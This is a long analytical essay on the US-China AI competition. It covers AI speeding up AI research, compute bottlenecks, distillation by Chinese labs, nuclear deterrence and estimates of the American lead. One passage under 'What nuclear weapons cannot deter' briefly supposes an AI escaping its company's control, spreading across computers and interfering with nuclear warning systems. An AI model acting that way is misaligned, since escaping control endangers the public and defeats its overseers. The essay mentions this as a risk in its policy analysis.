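Acceleration like this cannot last. The shrinking intervals add up to 20 months, so the United States would have to complete infinitely many doublings within a year. Some limit would stop the acceleration before then, and China would reach the same limit eight months after the United States. Acceleration would therefore give the leader enormous superiority for a brief period, which would become permanent only if the leader used it to keep China from catching up.

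### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

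Anthropic also gives each new model the task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the code three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. A Claude model that could see how each session ended rated Mythos's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

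These figures show that AI does much of the work of AI research, but they don't show that AI is improving faster. When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole process can go. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be only five times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

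In August 2026 the evidence on whether overall AI progress was speeding up was mixed. IFP, an American think tank, noted that Anthropic's own tests put the Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. IFP also warned that fully automating AI research might only sustain the current rate of progress.

The case for acceleration has strengthened since then. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, AI capabilities must advance at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did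 not take part in the investigation. Amodei dates the speedup to roughly this summer, so tests up to August could easily have missed it.

A one-time doubling of the pace would increase the leader's advantage once, without making it compound. If capability went from doubling every four months to doubling every two and stayed at that rate, an eight-month lead would go from a 4-fold capability advantage to a 16-fold one and remain there. The advantage would keep growing only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Cotra's conclusion that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year depends on that further assumption.

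### What decides between speeding up and fading out

The results of economic models of a software-driven acceleration depend on a parameter usually called r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labour.

If r is 1.5, the next doubling needs about 1.6 times as much research as the last one. With twice the labour, it takes about 80 percent as long, which is the accelerating case in the table. If r is 0.75, the next doubling needs about 2.5 times as much research and, even with twice the labour, takes about a quarter longer. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. Researchers do not know whether r is above or below 1.

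That calculation assumes that research needs only labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes on experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the effective returns by about two-thirds, to below 1.

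Its figures imply an r of roughly 1 before this correction. With compute fixed, doubling AI labour would then raise research output by only 26 percent, and each doubling of software would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. If one doubling took four months, the next three would take about six, ten and sixteen months. This case is the last row of the table, where the leader's advantage shrinks even though China copies nothing.

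But AI researchers might get by with fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that more labour can go into designing and choosing experiments carefully, so it is far from obvious that a shortage of compute would halt progress. In a 2025 research note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculated how much an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress with a fixed amount of compute. Under one common assumption about how hard it is to replace compute with labour, progress would become about 30 times faster. Software efficiency that now doubles every four months would then double about every four days.

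Davidson's ceiling is very sensitive to that assumption. He used a standard formula in which a parameter, ρ, becomes more negative as the two inputs become harder to substitute for each other. If both inputs have equal weight, a ρ of −0.2 limits the speedup to 32 times, and a ρ of −0.5 limits it to 4. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

Another reason to think compute matters is that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that work better the more compute a company uses, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A company with little compute cannot fully exploit these innovations, however good its researchers are.

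A shortage of compute would slow both countries, but China has less compute. The bottleneck that makes runaway acceleration less likely therefore helps the United States stay ahead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 makes the stronger claim that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that these companies can run more copies of the best AI models as researchers. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute did not.

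China can run a similar loop on a smaller scale. Chinese researchers have built a test of how well AI can write more efficient code for Huawei's chips, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Better code gets more work out of each chip, which matters most to a country short of chips. The American advisory on distillation found that MiniMax, a Chinese company, used Anthropic's coding tool to develop its software. As long as American companies sell such tools and Chinese companies can get around the restrictions, China will get some of the speedup too.

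### How past leads have eroded

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This record fits a roughly constant lead better than a steadily growing or disappearing one. But a lead of the same number of months may now matter more. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. At the new rate, a model seven months ahead would complete tasks more than three times as long as its rival could, up from twice as long.

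Individual breakthroughs have spread faster than the average. OpenAI released o1, the first model to gain much of its ability from reasoning at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek matched the approach with R1 four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. The paper concludes that a leader who speeds up can speed up its rivals too.

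Chinese companies also learn from each other. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, announced in July 2026, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that it came third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, repeats an explanation heard in the industry that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the rest of the gap by training it further. If that is right, one good laboratory can keep several others near the frontier.

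Open releases help American companies too. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Movement of researchers probably also favours the United States, the leader, although some take ideas back to China. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after allowing for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

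Espionage is harder to judge because the most successful thefts go undiscovered. Stealing a model's weights would immediately close the gap for that model, but the thief would still need the skill to build its successor. Arbel and Tokson think AI models are easier targets than nuclear secrets because they are stored in private companies' networked data centres.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which factories use to make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills learned only on the job. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and the knowledge people carry with them. This is true of algorithms, but the American lead in AI also rests on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, one of their two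 examples of a lasting lead. China can copy an idea in months and still lack the compute to get as much out of it as the United States can.

### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' joint advisory describes the practice as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies used reseller networks to get around American restrictions and greatly shortened their development time.

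The advisory is good evidence that distillation was widespread, but weaker evidence of how much it achieved. Its conclusion that distillation was central is based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and it does not measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied in training R1 and V3, but both came out months after the first R1, so they can have helped only with later versions.

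American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, an American official says that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have made real innovations of their own.

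The way models are trained gives the doubters some support. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use copied answers to give a model a starting point. The big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. That stage takes a lot of compute, and copying answers does not replace it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the copying by DeepSeek that Anthropic had reported in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, though Moonshot and MiniMax had copied far more.

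The White House said in April that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of one Z.AI model as a counterexample. If Lebovic is right, a developer can use distillation to help build a model that outperforms the original, at least in a narrow field.

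Epoch AI's estimate lies between these views and is the most useful, although it rests on patchy data. Epoch AI guesses that distillation helps a company as much as having several times more compute, which is still less than the tenfold disadvantage that many Chinese companies face. If distillation were equivalent to having four times the compute, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times. Both sides of the dispute could then be partly right, because distillation could be the largest single reason that Chinese companies stay close, while their own engineers would still have to close much of the gap.

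Chinese companies' dependence on distillation also makes the American lead less likely to vanish. A company that learns from a rival's answers has to wait for the rival to release a model. American companies can keep their best models for their own researchers or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and companies that relied on copying would then fall further behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies copy because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology firms need distillation less because they can get data from their own users. Cutting off distillation might therefore weaken Moonshot and strengthen Alibaba's position in China.

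### A lead in models and a lead in power

Better models give a country economic or military power only when people use them, and China has concentrated on using them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan says Chinese policymakers take AI very seriously but are less interested in AGI, and want to build AI into manufacturing, medicine and government. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says the diffusion of AI is "where the power actually lies". He reports that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them because they are good enough and cost about 5 percent as much.

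For many jobs, a country only needs a model that is good enough. Once a model can inspect car parts reliably, one four times as capable adds little. China's lag in such a field matters until its models are good enough, and after that the number of factories using them matters more. A lead in deployment may also compound. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheap to use AI across China's factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data.

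A lead in models also does not guarantee that the leader can act quickly on what they find. In its first weeks of wider use, Mythos found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than the people responsible for that software could repair them. Anthropic points out that drug trials, construction and elections will also take time, even if AI research speeds up enormously. These delays give a laggard time to catch up in the economy that it might not have in AI research.

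Some military uses may involve less delay. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones into service within weeks. If so, a lead of a few months would be long enough to use. But AI capabilities can also spread to a rival's military researchers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found researchers training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Papers and patents don't show what the armed forces have deployed, but they do show that a rival can draw on the leader's models in military work, where the leader would most like to keep its advantage.

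### Whether there is a level at which to settle

A constant lead would not be enough to create a level of AI capability at which both countries would be willing to stop. If China stays eight months behind while capability keeps doubling, each country still has much to gain by continuing. They would reach such a level only if progress slowed or better AI stopped bringing much more power.

The best evidence for such a level is economic. Many uses of AI need only a certain standard of performance, and the physical world limits how fast a better model can change anything. AI advances have also tended to spread to rivals, and a leader that expects them to catch up within a year has less to lose by accepting a common ceiling. But this evidence is weakest for hacking and weapons research, where a small advantage over an opponent may decide the outcome and both countries have the most reason to keep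 improving their AI.

Evidence from AI research counts more against a stable level than it did a year ago. If Anthropic is now advancing twice as fast as before, a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage, and both governments have less time to agree on where to stop. What kind of agreement could work depends on whether the acceleration will sustain itself, which is still unclear. If research depends heavily on experiments, a cap on compute would also slow software progress, and the leader's remaining advantage would shrink each year. The two countries could then create by agreement a stable level that the technology had not produced. If clever AI researchers can do without most of those experiments, the leader could obey the same cap and still pull away.

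Experiments could reduce the uncertainty. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute to measure how much their progress depends on it. American and Chinese laboratories could each do this without revealing a model or accepting a limit, and both governments would learn whether a cap on chips could keep the gap between them from widening or narrowing.

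## Whether nuclear weapons still limit what an AI lead can achieve

China can destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, however far ahead American AI is. If that remains true, the country that loses the AI race will still be too dangerous to conquer, and the United States and China already have part of what let Washington and Moscow agree to limit nuclear arms in 1972. If a large AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, the country behind would have much more to fear from losing and more reason to act early.

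### The two arsenals

The American and Chinese nuclear forces are very unequal. The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The Chinese figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, and the American figures come from SIPRI by way of The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*.

| | United States | China |
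|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 620 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles and aircraft | more than 1,700 | perhaps as many as 34 |

China had about 600 warheads a year earlier and is still building more. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the present American stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

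China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so it might have only a few dozen ready to fire if it were attacked by surprise. That makes it easier to disarm than its total of 620 warheads suggests. Kristensen and Korda describe signs that this is changing. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and American officials say privately that a Chinese submarine on almost continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads.

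### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Political scientist James Fearon, in a contribution to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so the size of its economy and armed forces mattered enormously. A state with nuclear weapons doesn't have to defeat the army first. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country still could not safely seize a nuclear rival's territory or overthrow its government.

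He compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one when its survival is at stake.

To escape this condition, the leader would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be less than 1 percent. Some information is also unavailable to any computer, such as which plan a general will choose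 by tossing a coin in private. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

Fearon worries more about people whom nuclear weapons do not deter. AI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help almost anyone spread distrust until a society can no longer act together. A government that releases a pathogen may face retaliation and infect its own people, but a terrorist may not care about either.

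His argument applies to states that have prepared their forces to survive an attack, so today it applies more strongly to the United States than to China.

### The case that AI could expose retaliatory forces

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then build satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors faster than its rival could respond. More accurate missiles might also let it use much smaller warheads, cutting deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might make it easier for leaders to order such an attack.

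Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater. Navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But an attacker would need to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers.

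Forecasts of how well submarines can hide differ mostly because they cover different periods. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and predicted that submarines would lose much of their advantage. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found no serious near-term threat to submarines that can now hide. Only AI processing of passive sonar offered a modest improvement in detection. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the same sensors and drones can protect submarines from the vessels hunting them.

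AI could make the distant forecasts come true sooner. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines goes on its first patrol. They offer this as an illustration and say there is little systematic evidence of how much AI speeds up science. Sensors also need trials at sea, which AI researchers cannot run inside a data centre.

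China's submarines are probably easier to find than America's. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the US Navy became good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s. Chinese submarines face a similar problem in reaching the Pacific. China has fitted its submarines with longer-range missiles, which should reduce their need to go there.

China also carries missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or under bridges. Finding them in satellite images is a pattern-recognition problem that suits AI well. The area an attacker must cover grows with the square of the time since it last saw a truck, so cutting that time from thirty minutes to ten reduces the area to a ninth. If China then doubled the trucks' speed, the area would grow fourfold.

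In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese scholar Li Bin doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's mobile missiles continuously, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* finds that simple changes in how a country operates its launchers can protect them today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Many defences, such as decoys and netting over roads, are cheap, so China would not need the best AI to use them. AI may even help more with hiding missiles than with finding them. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks suggested that deception could be AI's most important military use.

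**Command systems.** An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. Recent AI progress is most relevant here, since models such as Mythos are already very good at finding software flaws. Pimpale thinks an AI-assisted attack is unlikely to take over a warning system outright but might confuse or delay one.

Nuclear powers keep parts of their command systems off outside networks, maintain several separate communication channels, and bury some command posts up to 700 metres underground. An intruder would struggle to test an attack without revealing it, and the target country might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. Even a successful attack would gain only time, because engineers can restore communications and some forces can retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if Britain has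 been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

### Missile defence and the cost of building it

A missile travels between China and the United States in about half an hour, at about twenty times the speed of sound. In that time the defender has to detect it, predict its path, tell the warhead from decoys and hit it. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one American system under discussion at around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, for a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, and a desperate state might smuggle a bomb into a harbour.

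A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Suppose China had 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an American defence stopped 80 percent of the warheads China fired. The table assumes that each attempt to destroy a launcher or stop a warhead is independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that nothing lands, without a shield | Chance that nothing lands, with the shield |
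|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A mediocre shield therefore greatly improves the odds for a country that strikes first. But even with a shield that stops 95 percent of incoming warheads, the attacker would still face a nearly two-in-three chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. The shield's failures would probably not be independent, since a decoy that fools an AI system once may fool it everywhere.

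In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can always overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender could keep up. But Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, the interceptor would still cost about $3 million to $5 million. To match the missile's $1 million, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. It might do some of that, because production includes engineering work and parts whose prices reflect earlier research.

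Pimpale also assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same. China is likely to have similar AI some months later, and it already manufactures on an enormous scale. His scenario therefore requires a wide American lead that lasts through the years it takes to build the shield, which is possible if the lead compounds. But China would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and could start adding warheads or decoys before the shield was ready.

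AI that reads existing satellite images better would give China much less warning. Winter-Levy notes that Washington could adopt it almost invisibly. If AI improved within weeks and China needed years to change its forces, the United States might briefly know where most of those forces were. American leaders would still have to risk their cities on an untested system, so deterrence would probably hold. But Chinese officials could not be sure of that, or of whether the breakthrough had happened.

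### Why fear of losing a deterrent is dangerous

Because some doubt about its deterrent is enough to frighten a state, AI could make China fear a disarming strike long before the United States had the near certainty it would need to attempt one. RAND researchers warned, in a report described by Government Executive (2018), that even a modest improvement in locating missiles could badly weaken a state's sense of security.

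A frightened state can build more warheads, which costs money and alarms its rival. It can also keep missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a country shortened its decision time because it feared AI, an officer in Petrov's position would have less chance of judging correctly.

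*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes two extreme measures. A government might let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, in case AI-guided drones killed its leaders. Or it might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Both would make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely.

The last response is to act early, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's AI projects. Pruet and colleagues argue that whether a laggard does so depends on how suddenly it expects AI to give the leader an advantage. The laggard does better to wait if capability improves gradually, but attacking first may look less dangerous than waiting if one advance could leave it defenceless. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

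China's current nuclear expansion is not good evidence of such fear. It began before frontier AI became a military concern, and American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons gave Beijing other reasons to build. But those reasons are closely related to the fear, since they also concern how much of China's forces would survive an American attack.

### Whether nuclear weapons ever ended the search for advantage

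In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate, nuclear superiority was of little use, because neither could protect its cities by adding weapons. He knew that both governments had kept seeking superiority, and he thought they were largely mistaken.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press replied in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that the governments had understood their situation well. A secure deterrent is hard to build and a rival's new technology can undermine it, so states have good reason to keep competing. In a 2017 article they calculated that an American submarine missile's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent. Brendan Green similarly argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American officials in the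 1970s doubted the nuclear stalemate would last, and used arms control partly to steer the competition towards the quality of weapons, where the United States was stronger.

The underlying disagreement is about how much damage is too much. If AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of China's warheads, 62 would remain. Someone who agrees with Jervis would say this changes nothing important, because 62 warheads could still ruin the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a big difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a president who expected to lose fewer cities could make more believable threats.

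The record supports Lieber, Press and Green on what governments do. Washington hunted Soviet submarines and improved its missiles throughout the period when mutual vulnerability supposedly made this pointless, so it will probably use AI in the same way. Jervis makes the better argument about what these efforts achieve. In 2006 Lieber and Press warned that mutual assured destruction was coming to an end. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they repeated the warning seventeen years later. Between the two warnings, no country attempted a disarming strike, and Russia and China both built new weapons that would make one harder.

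Green's history also qualifies the lesson of the 1972 arms control agreements, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept seeking advantages that the agreements did not cover. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect the United States and China to do the same.

### What nuclear weapons cannot deter

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes justify the risk of being destroyed in return. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the loser of the AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. It is less clear whether nuclear threats would be believable over Taiwan, because both governments might care enough about it to run a serious risk of nuclear war.

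Nuclear weapons are even less useful against slow economic decline. If American AI made the United States ten times richer than China, Beijing could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over it, and there would be no obvious time to make the threat. But wealth alone has given countries little control over nuclear states. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and they still cannot make it give up its weapons. China could fall far behind economically and still control its most important decisions.

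It is less clear whether nuclear weapons would deter political interference. The Communist Party might regard an AI-driven propaganda campaign as a threat to its survival, but it could rarely prove who was responsible, and nuclear retaliation would be far out of proportion. Fearon expects such campaigns to cause more division than obedience.

Deterrence also fails against an AI accident. A company that loses control of its AI has not chosen to attack anyone, and the AI may have nothing a nuclear threat could put at risk. If it had spread across computers in many countries, destroying the city where it began would not stop it. A nuclear deterrent could add to the danger if the AI interfered with warning systems and one government blamed the other.

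### What this vulnerability could support

Nuclear deterrence could make a wider AI agreement easier to keep by reducing what the winner of a race can take. In the earlier example, winning was worth 1 and losing 0.2. Suppose nuclear weapons change these values to 0.8 and 0.4 because the winner can no longer dominate the loser. If restraint is still worth 1 in total, the leader can take 0.6 and the laggard 0.4. Both will then prefer restraint once the chance of losing control of AI exceeds about 17 percent, the same threshold as before.

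Nuclear deterrence gets the laggard better terms and gives both countries less reason to cheat. The leader would keep the agreement once the danger passed 25 percent instead of 30, and the laggard once it passed 50 percent instead of 70. These gains disappear if either government expects AI to defeat the other's deterrent.

The two countries could therefore try to protect deterrence directly. They might promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems, and say what they would do if an AI did so by accident. They could also build on their 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls that principle necessary but insufficient, because nobody has agreed on definitions or a way to hold governments to it. The paper recommends a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers.

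A more ambitious agreement would limit missile interceptors in space. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, since only the laggard would gain. But Washington accepted limits on missile defence as part of a trade in 1972, when it was ahead. It could now offer to limit its interceptors if China limited its growing arsenal. China has refused such limits while it has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it would probably want to keep building for some years. The United States would also have to restrict Golden Dome, the large missile shield it is pursuing.

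Neither bargain would require equal AI or equal arsenals. Fearon thinks the two countries also share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, though violations would be hard to spot because the same research has so many peaceful uses. The nuclear promises would also be hard to verify. Each country could count interceptors in orbit and silos on the ground, but it could not see the software that searches for its submarines, and a promise to stay out of command networks would lose its credibility once someone found an intruder.

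## How large the lead is and whether anyone can verify it

How far China is behind affects how much it has to fear from American AI and how much it should ask for in return for staying behind. In July 2026, two different claims about the gap both had evidence behind them. On 17 July, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Six days later, British and American government testers reported that the same model was far behind its American rivals at hacking.

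### Who has estimated the lead

The most careful estimates of the lead come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by combining the results of 35 models on 16 sets of problems. It used a statistical method that gives each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score, then uses the difference to estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

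The eight-month lead reflects a large difference in performance. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4. On a problem that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later put another Chinese model about six months behind overall, but only about four months behind at hacking.

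Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Fortune (2026). The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Business Today (2026) quotes the index's statement that the gap "has effectively closed". A 39-point lead is small, since it means voters would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means very little because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero. Voters asking everyday questions may also miss differences that matter in research or hacking.

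*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, which analyses companies for investors, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new record low of about 3 percent.

Some estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told Congress on Anthropic's behalf that DeepSeek's R1 model had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. The largest gap in Epoch AI's record since 2023 is 14 months, so Anthropic's figures make R1 look like an unusually large leap. McGuire's estimate of eight months matches CAISI's result from the same spring and may not be independent of it. According to CFR, DeepSeek said that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. A company has little reason to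 undersell its own product, so this is good evidence that the gap was real. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, report that Western experts usually put the lead at around six months.

| Source and date | American lead | Method | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, September 2025 | 18 months, then 6 after R1 | Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants export controls |
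| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Index of many tests | None obvious |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Tests it chose | Promoting its model |
| Stanford, April 2026 | 2.7% | Arena votes | None obvious |
| CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months | 16 sets of problems, some private | Belongs to the department that runs export controls |
| McGuire for CFR, May 2026 | 8 months | None given | Wants tighter export controls |
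| CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 months | Similar to May | As above |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, July 2026 | 6% | Performance scores | Sells research to investors |
| Volz and Metz, September 2026 | around 6 months | Experts' general view | Varies |
| China Daily, October 2026 | about 3% | Performance scores | State newspaper |
| Amodei, November 2026 | 6 to 12 months | None given | Heads Anthropic |

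The estimates in months mostly put the gap between six and eight months, while the percentages make it look tiny. The two measures can also seem to move in opposite directions. Seven weeks after China Daily reported the record low, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

### Why the estimates differ

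Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. Which of them is better depends on the test. These are CAISI's results from its May evaluation:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
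| Abstract puzzles, mostly private (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |

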